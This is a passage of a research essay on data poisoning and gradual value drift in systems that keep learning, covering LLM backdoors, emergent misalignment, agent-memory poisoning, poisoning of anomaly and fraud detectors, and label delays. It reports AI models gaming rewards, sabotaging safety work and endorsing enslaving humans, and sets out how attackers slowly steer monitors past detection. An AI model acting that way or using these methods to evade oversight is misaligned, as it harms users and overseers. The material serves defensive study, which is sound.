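A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training data. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that someone editing Wikipedia could control about 0.27% of one widely used pretraining dataset. That share is well over a thousand times larger.

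The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples in which it refused harmful requests, plus poisoned examples in which it complied if the trigger was present. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They got a similar result with GPT-3.5 Turbo, using OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. This backdoor is closer to a change in values because it stops the model from refusing harmful requests, though only for people who know the trigger phrase.

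Hillel and colleagues suggest that dilution is so weak because the poisoned examples all push the model in the same direction, while most clean examples are about something else and don't counteract them. An experiment on false facts supports this explanation, since its clean data directly contradicted the poison and the share of poison mattered a great deal. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, trained small Qwen models on text that stated a set of facts correctly in some places and incorrectly in others, such as giving gold's atomic number as 78 instead of 79. When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer only 5% to 9% of the time. At 50%, the rate was 27% to 33%. It passed 55% only when at least 90% of the statements were false, although the paper's abstract implies that half would be enough.

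Feedback from honest users probably protects a model best on subjects they often discuss. Thousands of people will correct a chatbot that gets the capital of France wrong, but few will rate an answer about an obscure drug interaction, and none will happen to use an attacker's secret trigger. Extra feedback about recipes and spreadsheets does little to protect the model in either of those cases.

None of this shows that 250 votes could corrupt a commercial chatbot, because the attacker in Souly and colleagues' experiments writes whole training examples, which a user with a rating button can't do. Later training might also undo the damage. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) use "persistence" to mean an attack's ability to survive later training, and treat it as separate from whether the attack works at first. Souly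 and colleagues found that continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch to German. They didn't test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive a real developer's safety training, so they don't claim to have shown a complete attack.

### Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

Clean data can even make poisoned data more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a copy of the small model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on these lists, and it still answered in English.

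The researchers then added 100,000 clean number lists to the training data, which the ordinary model had written for people with other names or no name. The new model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. Training longer on the poisoned lists alone had no such effect, and using 20 times as many of them produced German in at most 4% of answers. In another small model, Gemma 3 4B, adding clean lists raised the share of German answers from 0% to 98.7%.

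Every poisoned example contained a list of numbers and the name Michael, so the examples didn't indicate which of the two went with German. Clarke and colleagues suggest that training links German to the more prominent feature, the lists, and that the German doesn't show up in ordinary conversation because people rarely ask for lists of numbers. The clean lists break that link because they come from a model that wasn't using German, leaving the name as the only feature that still distinguishes the German-speaking source.

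They express this in a simple regression model, which predicts what fraction $L$ of the trait appears when someone uses the trigger in conversation:

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. The similarity $q$ ranges from 0, for clean data unrelated to the poisoned task, to 1, for data from the same task without the trigger. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. Clarke and colleagues set $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$ for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, $L$ is 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 0.76, but adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03.

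The close match to the measured 72% isn't strong evidence for the formula, since Clarke and colleagues chose the constants themselves. But the formula also predicts that similarity matters, and their experiments support this. The German disappeared when they replaced the clean lists with general instructions and answers, and also when they removed the names from the data.

The effect extends to harmful conduct. In another experiment, the poisoned examples showed a model gaming the test it was graded on, under a system prompt that told it only to pass the grading script. After training on only these examples, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under that prompt, compared with 4.3% before this training. When the poisoned examples made up only a fifth of the data and the rest was ordinary answers to similar tasks, the rate rose to 15.7%. Under a normal prompt,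 it stayed at about 4.5%.

An operator could miss this kind of attack by training a test model on a suspicious batch of data, seeing no change, and then adding the batch to everyone else's data. Ordinary users would then unknowingly supply the clean contrast the attack needs. However, Clarke and colleagues built their poison deliberately, fine-tuned only small language models, and needed about 500 poisoned examples to get an effect in the German experiment. They also cite cases where dilution does work, including one by Rando and Tramèr in which poisoning less than about 5% of the preference data failed to create a backdoor that worked whatever the request.

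Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. Reading the data is therefore not a reliable defence either.

### From false facts to changed conduct

To cause value drift, an attacker may not need to poison the training data on each subject separately, which would take a lot of work. The effects of training on one narrow subject can spread to others, as they did when Kaplan fine-tuned small models on harmful medical advice.

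In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) altered the written reasoning in public training examples but kept the questions and the correct final answers. For example, they changed the reasoning in chemistry problems so that a model trained on them would recommend a particular product when asked about online privacy. In models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, the attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time on subjects that the poisoned data didn't cover. The poisoned datasets also raised scores on standard reasoning tests by 10% to 15%, which would give a developer who compares datasets by test score a reason to choose a poisoned one.

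In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported a much broader change, known as emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on code with deliberate security flaws. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026), the model then gave stereotypically malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Kwon's blog post *Emergent Misalignment* reports that one fine-tuned model wrote that AI should enslave humans.

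Owain Evans, one of the original researchers, describes the controls in a talk also called *Emergent Misalignment*. Training on secure code caused no misalignment. Training on insecure code caused almost none when the user had asked for it and given a reason. So the flawed code can't be the whole explanation, and the model seems to have picked up something about why an assistant would write such code. Unlike a jailbroken model, it still refused most harmful requests, so an operator who measured only refusals could have missed much of the change.

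Researchers disagree about why this happens. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists several explanations, including that training strengthens a villainous character the model had already learned to imitate, and that the model infers a bad intention from the examples. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, 2026) suggests that the effect spreads because becoming bad in general fits the training data better, and is more stable, than behaving badly on the training subject alone. A model can learn the narrower behavior, but only if researchers add a penalty that keeps it from changing elsewhere.

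Reinforcement learning, which Cursor uses to train Composer, can also cause emergent misalignment, as Wang and colleagues showed in reasoning models. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Evans describes an Anthropic experiment in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks. The model became misaligned more broadly, and attempted sabotage when researchers used it for safety work in a real codebase. Composer also learned to game its reward, but nothing in Cursor's account suggests that this behavior spread beyond coding.

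Emergent misalignment is real but less uniform than the early examples suggest. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes it as broad, but with large differences between questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that the measured rate of misalignment changes substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, or when researchers change the threshold for calling an answer misaligned.

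*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) shows how easily these experiments can mislead. A few well-behaved training examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost immediately, but most of this effect was an artefact of response length, which differed between the good and bad examples. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could make the models misaligned and aligned again over repeated cycles. An operator who relied on the first result would have overestimated how quickly ordinary good feedback repairs a model.

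It isn't clear how much emergent misalignment a user with a rating button could cause. In the studies that found it, researchers wrote or selected whole training sets, and "stereotypically malicious" answers would be easy to notice in a product. But Hillel and colleagues used votes alone to promote insecure code. They then tested the model's general knowledge, which was fine, but not its conduct on unrelated subjects. Repeating their experiment with Betley's questions would show whether votes for bad code can also make a model's behavior worse in general.

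### Poisoning an agent's notes

An attacker can also try to get a false or harmful note into an agent's stored memory, for instance by telling a coding agent that the company no longer requires approval before deleting files. If the agent saves this as a lesson, it may act on it in every later task where it retrieves the note.

Chaudhari and colleagues review earlier attacks that steered a model's reasoning without any training, by planting examples or instructions in its prompt. These attacks are of limited practical use because someone has to tamper with the prompt each time the model runs. Stored memory could remove this obstacle, because the agent puts the planted text back into its own prompt.

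Extra honest examples might dilute a poisoned training set, but even a thousand honest notes about other subjects don't weaken a false note about deletions if the agent retrieves it. The harm depends mostly on who shares the memory. When each user has a separate memory, attackers mainly mislead their own agent. One user's note can reach everyone if the operator pools lessons from all users, which is the main attraction of learning from deployment.

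### Laboratory models and deployed ones

Researchers measured all the attacks in this section on models they had trained themselves. Souly and colleagues used a commercial model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, but poisoned only their own fine-tuned copy, which no other customer received. Hillel and colleagues generated their feedback instead of collecting it through a live product, so their attack never had to get past account limits, spam detection or a developer's choice of which ratings to use.

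Deployed systems provide much weaker evidence. Neither GPT-4o nor Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a documented case of outsiders deliberately shifting a deployed model's values. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the widely used model too flattering, but no attacker is known to have been involved. Many users did attack Tay, though there is no clear sign that it learned from them.

Exploring Possibility Space quotes a Hacker News post by the developer of a chatbot much smaller than Tay, which turned "casually racist" a day or two after its release. The developer traced the change to one especially vitriolic user through the conversation logs, which outside observers of Tay lacked, and left the bot running to see whether it would recover. A few months later it was much less racist, though it still said something offensive from time to time. This is an anecdote about a simple program,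 and the user may have just been talking the way they normally did.

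## How far a patient attacker can move a model

Most of the attacks described so far work within a few rounds of training. If a model keeps learning, an attacker can also make many small changes over a long period, each of which looks normal when it arrives. How far these changes can move the model depends on how it learns, and researchers have worked out the exact answer for some very simple models.

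### A detector that follows its own average

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, studied a detector that learns what normal data looks like and flags everything else. Security tools have used such detectors to spot attacks on web servers. The detector keeps a running average of the data and accepts a new point if it lies within a fixed radius $r$ of that average. It then moves the average slightly towards that point.

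Suppose a detector checks only the length of web requests. The 1,000 requests it has processed average 500 characters, and it accepts any request within a radius of 100 characters of that average. To get a malicious request of 900 characters accepted, an attacker has to raise the average to 800, a shift of 3 radii.

Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker can add data but can't alter or delete what is already there. They also assume that the attacker always knows how the detector works and what its current average is. Knowing the average is a fairly realistic assumption, because anyone who can watch the same traffic can estimate it.

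Points further from the average move it more, but the detector rejects any point beyond the radius. The best attack therefore places each point as far toward the target as the detector will accept. In the example, the first request has 600 characters, which moves the average to about 500.1. The next request can then have 600.1 characters, and so on.

### What forgetting costs

If the detector remembers everything, each new point counts for less than the one before. With $n$ initial points, the first attack point moves the average by $1/(n+1)$ of a radius, the second by $1/(n+2)$, and so on. After $i$ attack points, the displacement $D$, measured in radii, is

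$$D = \frac{1}{n+1} + \frac{1}{n+2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n+i} \;\le\; \ln\left(1 + \frac{i}{n}\right)$$

The distance the average moves grows with the logarithm of the number of points the attacker adds, so the number of points needed rises exponentially with the distance. Moving the average by 3 radii takes at least $1{,}000 \times (e^3 - 1)$, or 19,086 points. Barreno and colleagues published a lower bound on the attacker's work in 2006, and Kloft and Laskov call the early results for unlimited memory surprisingly optimistic.

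The result is much worse if the detector keeps a fixed window of $n$ points and drops an old one whenever it accepts a new one. Every attack point then moves the average by $1/n$ of a radius, however long the attack has been going on:

$$D = \frac{i}{n}$$

In this case, 3,000 points are enough. The formula holds exactly if the detector discards a point equal to its current average, and on average if it discards one at random. Kloft and Laskov also tried discarding the stored point nearest to the new one, which should preserve more of the honest data, but the displacement still grew linearly. In tests with real web traffic and 20 known exploits, the attacker never had to replace more than 35% of the stored points.

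Both formulas assume that the attacker supplies all the new data. Usually honest users supply most of it, and their data pulls the average back. If the attacker supplies a share $v$, the expected displacement levels off at

$$D = \frac{v}{1 - v}$$

If the attacker sends 5% of requests, the average length in the example stops rising at about 505.3 characters. At that point, the attacker's requests are 100 characters above the average and the other 95% are on average 5.3 characters below it, so their effects cancel out. To hold the average at 800, the attacker would need to send 75% of all requests.

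| Displacement in radii | Attack points, unlimited memory | Attack points, fixed window | Share of data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 198 | 180 | 15% |
| 1 | 1,719 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 19,086 | 3,000 | 75% |
| 5 | 147,414 | 5,000 | 83% |

An attacker with a small share gains little from a long attack. With a window of 1,000 and a 5% share, the average gets 95% of the way to its limit after about 3,150 requests, and another year of requests moves it almost no further. A larger window slows the attack but doesn't lower the limit, since $n$ doesn't appear in it.

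A detector that never discards old data can't keep up with honest change. Suppose that honest requests become slightly longer permanently. A detector that keeps only the latest 1,000 requests has fully adjusted after 1,000 new ones. A detector that has already seen 100,000 requests and keeps them all needs 900,000 new ones to get 90% of the way. Discarding old data lets a detector adapt, but it also lets an attacker steer it. An operator can choose how quickly the detector discards data, but no setting allows only honest change.

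### When the detector starts rejecting honest data

The limit for an attacker with a small share depends on an assumption that Kloft and Laskov call artificial. They first assume that the detector accepts all honest data, however far its average has moved. But a detector whose average had reached 800 characters would reject every honest request of about 500 characters, so those requests could not pull the average back down.

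The detector starts rejecting honest requests much earlier than that. Suppose honest requests are spread evenly between 400 and 600 characters. When the average reaches 510, the detector rejects requests shorter than 410 characters, which would have lowered the average most. When the calculation includes these rejections, an attacker with a 5% share can move the average by about 0.11 radii, twice as far as before. An attacker with a share of more than 20% can move it without limit. In that case, the honest requests never lower the average enough to offset the attacker's requests, and their effect weakens once the average has moved by a full radius.

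Kloft and Laskov restore a limit by watching for false alarms. If the detector rejects more than a fraction $\alpha$ of honest data, the operator reloads a safe earlier version and temporarily stops updating. The expected displacement is then at most

$$D \le \frac{v + \alpha(1 - v)}{(1 - v)(1 - \alpha)}$$

For an attacker with a 5% share, the limit is 0.058 radii if the operator stops at 0.5% false alarms, which is close to the original limit of 0.053. It rises to 0.17 radii if the operator tolerates 10% false alarms.

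To use this rule, the operator needs a reliable estimate of the false alarm rate before the data reaches the detector. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data back until there is enough of it, for instance for 24 hours. They don't analyse what happens after a sudden legitimate change, which also makes the detector reject legitimate data. Learning would then stop when the operator most needs it. An attacker who only wants to keep a model out of date could try to trigger the rule.

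Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on web requests recorded at a German research institute. They calculated what share of traffic an attacker would need to supply for each of the 20 exploits. The shares ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%. They then simulated the attack for an exploit with a predicted threshold of 15.2%. As the theory predicted, the attack failed when the attacker supplied 14% of the data and succeeded at 16%.

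A low limit on displacement protects a system only if nothing dangerous lies just outside what it already accepts. In the same test, the exploits lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary, so an attacker with a 5% share would fall just short of hiding the easiest one.

All the versions that limit the attacker's share of the data still assume that the average of the honest data stays the same. This simplifies the mathematics, but a detector needs to keep learning only if that average changes.

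### Boiling-frog attacks on network detectors

In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) attacked a more complicated detector, which looks for floods of malicious traffic on a backbone network (the long-distance links that join cities). It uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few patterns that account for most of the variation in normal traffic. Four patterns were enough on Abilene, an American research network. The detector raises an alarm when too much of the traffic doesn't fit these patterns.

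An attacker who plans to flood one route prepares by sending extra traffic along it in uneven amounts. The detector learns that big swings on this route are normal, so the later flood doesn't stand out. In the main version of the attack, the attacker knows only the current traffic on one link and adds more whenever that link is already busier than usual. After a week in which this raised average traffic on the affected links by 10%, the detector missed 28% of floods, up from 3.67%. At 20%, it was close to guessing at random. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) reported in a shorter paper, *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, that giving the detector more patterns to work with did not help.

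An increase of this size within one week is easy to notice, so the researchers also tried a slower version. They named it "Boiling Frog" after the folk tale that a frog will stay in a pot if the water heats up slowly enough. The operator retrains the detector every week on the previous week's traffic, leaving out anything the detector flagged. The attacker starts with a little extra traffic and adds more each week. These are the results after three weeks:

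| Weekly growth in traffic on the attacked links | Floods missed |
|---|---|
| None | 3.67% |
| 5% | 50% |
| 15% | More than 70% |

The attacker would have needed to increase traffic by about 18% to make the detector miss half of the floods after only one week of preparation.

Leaving flagged data out of training did little to stop the slow attack. When traffic grew by 5% a week or less, the detector rejected only about 5% of the extra traffic. At 15% a week, it rejected much more at first, but it was trained on the traffic it let through, and after about a month its rejection rate had dropped to the same low level. Each week's detector filtered the next one's training data, so mistakes accumulated. Any check that compares a new version only with the one before it has a similar weakness.

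Rubinstein and colleagues ran the multi-week attacks on simulated traffic that stayed stable apart from the attack. Their six months of real data from Abilene changed too much from week to week for the detector to work consistently, even without an attacker. Using simulated traffic makes the exact percentages less certain, though stable traffic should be easier to defend. They point out that when honest traffic is also changing, a detector can't tell ordinary drift from poisoning.

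### How ANTIDOTE resists

PCA is easy to manipulate because it relies on variance, which squares each point's distance from the mean. A point ten times as far away counts a hundred times as much, so a few extreme measurements can outweigh many ordinary ones.

Rubinstein and colleagues' defence, ANTIDOTE, replaces variance with the median absolute deviation. This is the median distance of the points from their median, multiplied by a constant. For the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the median is 3 and the distances from it are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2, so the median distance is 1. If an attacker changes the 5 to 500, the median distance is still 1, but the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, rises from 1.6 to 222.

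ANTIDOTE searches for the patterns in traffic with the largest median absolute deviation. It also uses medians to set its alarm threshold, and it allows for more large deviations than a normal distribution would produce. Statisticians describe an estimate's resistance to corrupted data by its breakdown point, the fraction of the data an attacker must control to move the estimate as far as they like. The breakdown point of the median absolute deviation is one half, but an attacker can move the variance that far with a single data point if nothing limits the point's size.

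Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, reports that PCA and ANTIDOTE performed similarly on clean data. With 10% extra traffic from the attacker, PCA got significantly worse and ANTIDOTE only slightly. In one illustration with 35% poisoning, the main pattern that PCA had learned shifted sharply towards the attacker's route, while ANTIDOTE's moved noticeably less. Some routes were vulnerable under PCA even without poisoning. Its patterns followed the traffic between Chicago and Los Angeles so closely that a flood there would hardly have stood out. ANTIDOTE mostly removed this weakness.

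This is a good defence because it has little downside when nobody is attacking. But it gives less weight to unusual data, and honest users can produce unusual data too. If a new service starts to produce 10% of a network's traffic, a detector based on medians may be slow to classify that traffic as normal.

### Water plants and a finding that did not last

*Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) found much more resistance in detectors that protect industrial plants. These detectors were autoencoders, neural networks that compress sensor readings and then try to reconstruct them. An alarm goes off if the reconstruction differs too much from the readings. The operator retrains the network on recent readings that raised no alarm, so an attacker who has taken over a sensor can influence what the network learns. Such an attacker might want to report a low water level while a tank is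 full, so that the plant keeps filling it until it overflows.

Kravchik and Shabtai tried to hide ten attacks recorded at a small water treatment plant in Singapore built for research. They couldn't hide any at full strength, but they could hide four after making the false readings less extreme. They then blocked three of those four by giving the detector two more related sensors, and the last by halving the alarm threshold. They suggested that readings from a physical process depend on each other so closely that a network can't learn to accept a false one without also getting normal ones wrong. For instance, a tank's level has to agree with the flow into it.

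Two years later, *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022), a larger study that included the same two researchers, largely reversed this finding. When the detector processed two readings at a time, the researchers hid all seven of the water-plant attacks they tried, using between 1 and 11 poisoned samples for each. Each sample was a whole stretch of false readings. When the detector processed 30 readings at a time, they hid six of the seven attacks but needed 5 to 39 samples.

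They also attacked a simulated chemical plant, which is harder because the plant's controllers react to every false reading. They had to train one model to predict the plant's reaction and another to predict whether a dose of poison would shut the plant down too early. All four attacks worked, with 4 to 11 samples each. The detector had raised 73 to 349 alerts per attack without poisoning. After poisoning, it raised none for three attacks and 71 for the fourth, but those came just before the plant shut down, too late to be useful.

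The two papers recreated the water-plant attacks differently, which may explain part of the gap. The first used the recorded readings, many of them far outside the normal range, and the second applied similar changes to normal data. The later result deserves more weight because it covers more plants and includes one that responds to the attack. Both papers assume that the attacker knows the detector completely. But when Kravchik and colleagues used poison designed for an autoencoder on a different type of network, it failed in all 70 tests, though it did bring the false readings closer to being accepted.

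Their best idea for a defence was to run two detectors side by side, one on short stretches of data and one on long stretches. In a test on artificial signals, hiding an attack took 8 samples against one detector alone, 5 against the other, and 62 against both together.

These results are consistent with the limit for an attacker who supplies a small share of the data. An attacker who has taken over a sensor supplies all of its readings, so no honest readings from that sensor pull the model back.

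### Why language models have no such limit

Nobody has derived a comparable limit for language models. The change in an average is easy to calculate, and a long web request changes only the average length. But one training example can affect many of a language model's behaviours at once, as the experiments on emergent misalignment showed.

The detector also limits the effect of each point by rejecting any point outside its radius. A developer can cap how far an update moves a language model's weights, but this doesn't cap the change in behaviour, because even a small movement in the weights might turn a refusal into compliance. A large movement might change only the model's choice of words.

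Honest data also corrects a language model less reliably than it corrects the detector, where every honest point pulls the average back as soon as it has moved. Most of a language model's honest data leaves the attacker's change in place, so the formula could be badly misleading. For the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues gave their largest model, it predicts a displacement of less than two millionths of a radius, yet the backdoor worked.

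Researchers disagree about which quantity a formula for the effect of poisoning should use. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples mattered and their share of the data hardly did. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes an attack that depended on the share instead, with 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 working as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Clarke and colleagues found that adding clean data made the poison stronger. Each result may be right for its own kind of attack, but an operator doesn't know in advance which kind to expect.

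Even if the attacker's share of the votes is what matters, it isn't clear which votes to count. Suppose an attacker casts 50 votes on answers about an obscure drug interaction, honest users cast 5 on the same subject, and the developer collects a million votes in total. The attacker has 0.005% of all the votes but 91% of those on that subject. The formula for the simple detector gives a displacement of 0.00005 radii using the first share and 10 using the second. Which figure is closer to the truth depends on how much votes about other subjects affect answers about this one, and nobody can yet calculate that for a language model. Limiting how much each user can contribute would reduce both shares, provided the attacker can't easily open more accounts.

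## What fraud detection shows about late and missing evidence

Banks and payment companies that retrain their fraud detectors often don't learn whether a payment was fraudulent until weeks later, and for some payments they never find out. Both problems are usually worse for developers who train language models on user feedback.

### How a card-fraud system learns

Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe a system based on their industrial partner's. Fixed rules block obviously fraudulent payments. The rest go through, and a classifier then scores each one by comparing it with the cardholder's past spending. Investigators phone the cardholders behind the most suspicious payments and record whether each payment was genuine. They have time to check only a few each day.

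Most other labels arrive much later. Some cardholders notice a payment they didn't make and dispute it. If nobody disputes a payment within a set period, such as a month, the company assumes it was genuine and trains the classifier on it with that label. A fraud that both the classifier and the cardholder miss therefore enters the training data with the wrong label, even though no attacker has changed the labels.

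The earlier paper *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2015) tested how best to combine the two kinds of label. Its main dataset, from 2013, had about 160,000 payments a day, of which about 304 were fraudulent. The tests assumed that investigators could check 100 payments a day and that the other labels arrived after seven days.

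The usual approach is to train one classifier on all the labels together. The 700 payments that investigators had checked in the past week then hardly matter, because the training data also includes more than two million older payments. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues instead trained one classifier on the checked payments and another on the delayed labels, and averaged their estimates of the probability of fraud:

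$$P(\text{fraud}) = \frac{P_{\text{checked}} + P_{\text{delayed}}}{2}$$

This raised the share of alerts that were real frauds from 56% to 70%. On a smaller dataset from 2014, the share rose from 56% to 66%. Even at 70%, the 100 daily alerts would catch less than a quarter of the day's frauds, and the company would have to wait for cardholders to report the rest.

The later study used more than 75 million payments. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues joined non-consecutive months to simulate sudden concept drift (a change in the data or in the correct answers, whatever the cause). Performance fell by 7.7% for the combined system and by 12.5% for a classifier trained only on delayed labels.

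Copying this method for a chatbot would be risky. The combined system lets 700 labels determine half of each score, which is reasonable because the company's own investigators supply them. But a chatbot's fastest feedback comes from its users, some of whom may be attackers.

### Payments that never reveal their outcome

The classifier in these studies scored payments that had already gone through. A system that blocks payments has a further problem, because no one ever finds out whether a blocked payment was fraudulent.

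In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk published in 2018, Manapat explains how this affected Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses. He says Stripe trained a model at the end of 2013 on payments from January to September and tested it on October's. It left out November and December to give cardholders time to dispute payments. The model did well, so Stripe began to block payments that scored above 50.

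A year later, the same procedure produced a much worse model, mainly because the first model had blocked many fraudulent payments. This left the second model with few examples of the frauds that the first one was good at catching. Manapat says that changes in fraudsters' behavior couldn't account for such a large drop in performance, but an operator who saw only the drop could easily have blamed an attacker.

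One simple remedy is to estimate the missing outcomes from similar payments. *SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) tested this at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. The system uses a language model to rate each payment's risk from 1 to 5 and would block those rated 4 or 5. To estimate how many payments rated 4 were legitimate, the researchers used the outcomes of payments rated 3, which had gone through. They could check this estimate because every payment in their data had gone through, including those rated 4, but a company that was blocking payments rated 4 would have no outcomes to check it against.

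### Letting some blocked payments through

Stripe's remedy was to let a small random share of suspicious payments through and see what happened. Manapat illustrates this with made-up figures for a million payments, with 5% of the would-be blocks let through:

| Score | Payments | Let through | Frauds among those let through | Estimated frauds in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 | 900,000 | 900,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
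| Above 50 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 80,000 |

Each suspicious payment that went through stands for 20 such payments, so Stripe multiplies the 4,000 frauds by 20. The model catches about 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%. Without the weights, it would appear to catch only 4,000 of 14,000, or 29%. The sample also shows that about a fifth of the payments above the threshold are legitimate. Stripe also gives the suspicious payments that went through a weight of 20 when it trains the next model.

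Letting these payments through adds 4,000 frauds to the 10,000 that the model misses anyway. If each one costs $50, the company loses $200,000 to get this information. It can reduce the loss by letting through more payments with scores just above 50, where the model is least certain, and very few with scores near 100. It then weights each payment that gets through by $1/p$, where $p$ is the payment's probability of getting through.

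The estimates become unstable when the probability of letting a payment through is very small. If Stripe lets through one in 10,000 payments with a score of 100, each payment it lets through has a weight of 10,000. Stripe measured performance over the previous 90 days, and its estimates jumped whenever one of these payments entered or left that period.

Fraudsters may also try the same card repeatedly. If Stripe decided separately on each attempt, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one payment through. Manapat recommends making one random decision for the whole checkout session, because the calculation is valid only if the cases are independent. This also stops a fraudster from gaining by retrying within a session.

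The random choice is essential. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues also tried to correct a biased sample with weights, but the weights didn't improve their classifier. Investigators had checked the payments that looked riskiest, so the correction gave the least weight to the payments most likely to be fraudulent. Payments that looked safe had almost no chance of being checked, and weighting can't recover information that nobody collected. Stripe sets the probabilities itself, so it can make sure none is zero.

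### Building a good record before cashing out

In bust-out fraud, someone opens a credit account, pays the bills on time for months, then spends up to the limit and disappears. Suppose a fraudster spends and repays $300 a month for a year, and the lender raises the limit to $10,000. All 12 repayments are real, so a model that learns from them has correct data but may still rate the account as safe. No cardholder will dispute the final purchases, because the fraudster is the cardholder. The lender notices only when the bill goes unpaid, and may mistake the fraud for an ordinary bad debt.

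Trusting established accounts is usually sensible. In the Coinbase data, 4.0% of payments from accounts with at least three earlier payments were fraudulent, compared with 5.0% of all payments. Tan and colleagues suggest that their conventional detector, CatBoost, had learned to treat accounts with long histories as safer. Their language model, which they hadn't trained on fraud, compared each payment with up to 15 earlier ones from the same account. Across all payments, the share of stolen money it caught was 8 percentage points lower than CatBoost's, but for accounts with at least three earlier payments, it was 33 points higher.

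The language model did use the details of each history. When Tan and colleagues swapped in another customer's history, the model blocked 61% of payments instead of 4.5%. A long record can therefore help expose fraud if the detector looks for behavior that departs from it, but this check works better against someone who hijacks an account than against someone who has shaped its whole history.

In *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023) simulated thieves who gradually build up a false record. The thief controls a victim's bank account through malware, studies the victim's transfers and makes small ones that look similar. If the detector misses a fraudulent transfer, the bank stores it as legitimate and later trains the detector on it. The thief then steals larger amounts. Over two simulated months, the detectors caught fraud against most victims, but often only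 after the thief had taken a lot of money.

Retraining every week instead of every two weeks made no substantial difference. One possible reason is that a missed theft not only adds a bad example to the training data but also becomes part of the victim's history, so the next theft looks less unusual even before the bank retrains the model.

Methods that look for strange training examples did little to stop the attack, because the thefts resembled ordinary transfers. Paladini and colleagues had more success altering real transfers to resemble such thefts and training the detector to recognise them as fraud. This usually reduced the losses, but it raised false alarms by 13% to 83%, depending on the model. The experiment relied mostly on synthetic frauds, so it is better evidence that the attack can work than of how much real thieves would steal.

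A developer who gives more weight to ratings from established users would be vulnerable to the same trick. If an account's weight rises from 1 to 10 after a year of sensible ratings, an attacker with 100 old accounts has as much influence as 1,000 new users. Building this record would be cheaper than building the credit record needed for bust-out fraud, because sensible ratings take time but no money. A developer can limit the damage by capping the weight of every account.

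### When the next attack is different

Short attacks can end before any labels arrive. The Coinbase data included a burst of 206 related frauds in one week. Labels took two weeks to arrive in the test, so no detector could learn from the burst before it ended. A CatBoost model retrained every month caught 9 percentage points more of these frauds than one that was never retrained. The language model caught 38 points more without any new labels, because it could use signs of unusual activity in each account's recent payments. Over the whole nine weeks, however, the full system's lead over the retrained CatBoost was not statistically significant when both blocked the same number of payments.

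Even prompt retraining may prepare a detector only for the previous attack. Rivas and Piplai (2026), in *Contrastive Adversarial Agents for Intentional Drift Induction in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, trained several simulated attackers to disguise malicious network traffic and rewarded each for using a different method from the others. The defender retrained its detector after every attack. In one test, four successive attacks reduced accuracy to 89%, 35%, 7% and 4%, and retraining brought it back to between 88% and 98% each time. The attackers changed numerical descriptions of network packets, so the results may overstate what such attackers could do with real traffic.

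Other recent work on fraud tends to set the attacker an easier task. *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models* (2025) reports that poisoning cut a model's detection rate for fraudulent insurance claims from 88% to 47%. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, describes how attackers might reverse the labels on past loans so that a model approves risky borrowers. But Paladini and colleagues point out that an outsider usually can't edit a bank's labels. *FRAUD-RLA* (2025) describes an attack that uses reinforcement learning to get past card-fraud detectors, but leaves the delay caused by human checks to future work.

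### Ratings, refusals and late harm

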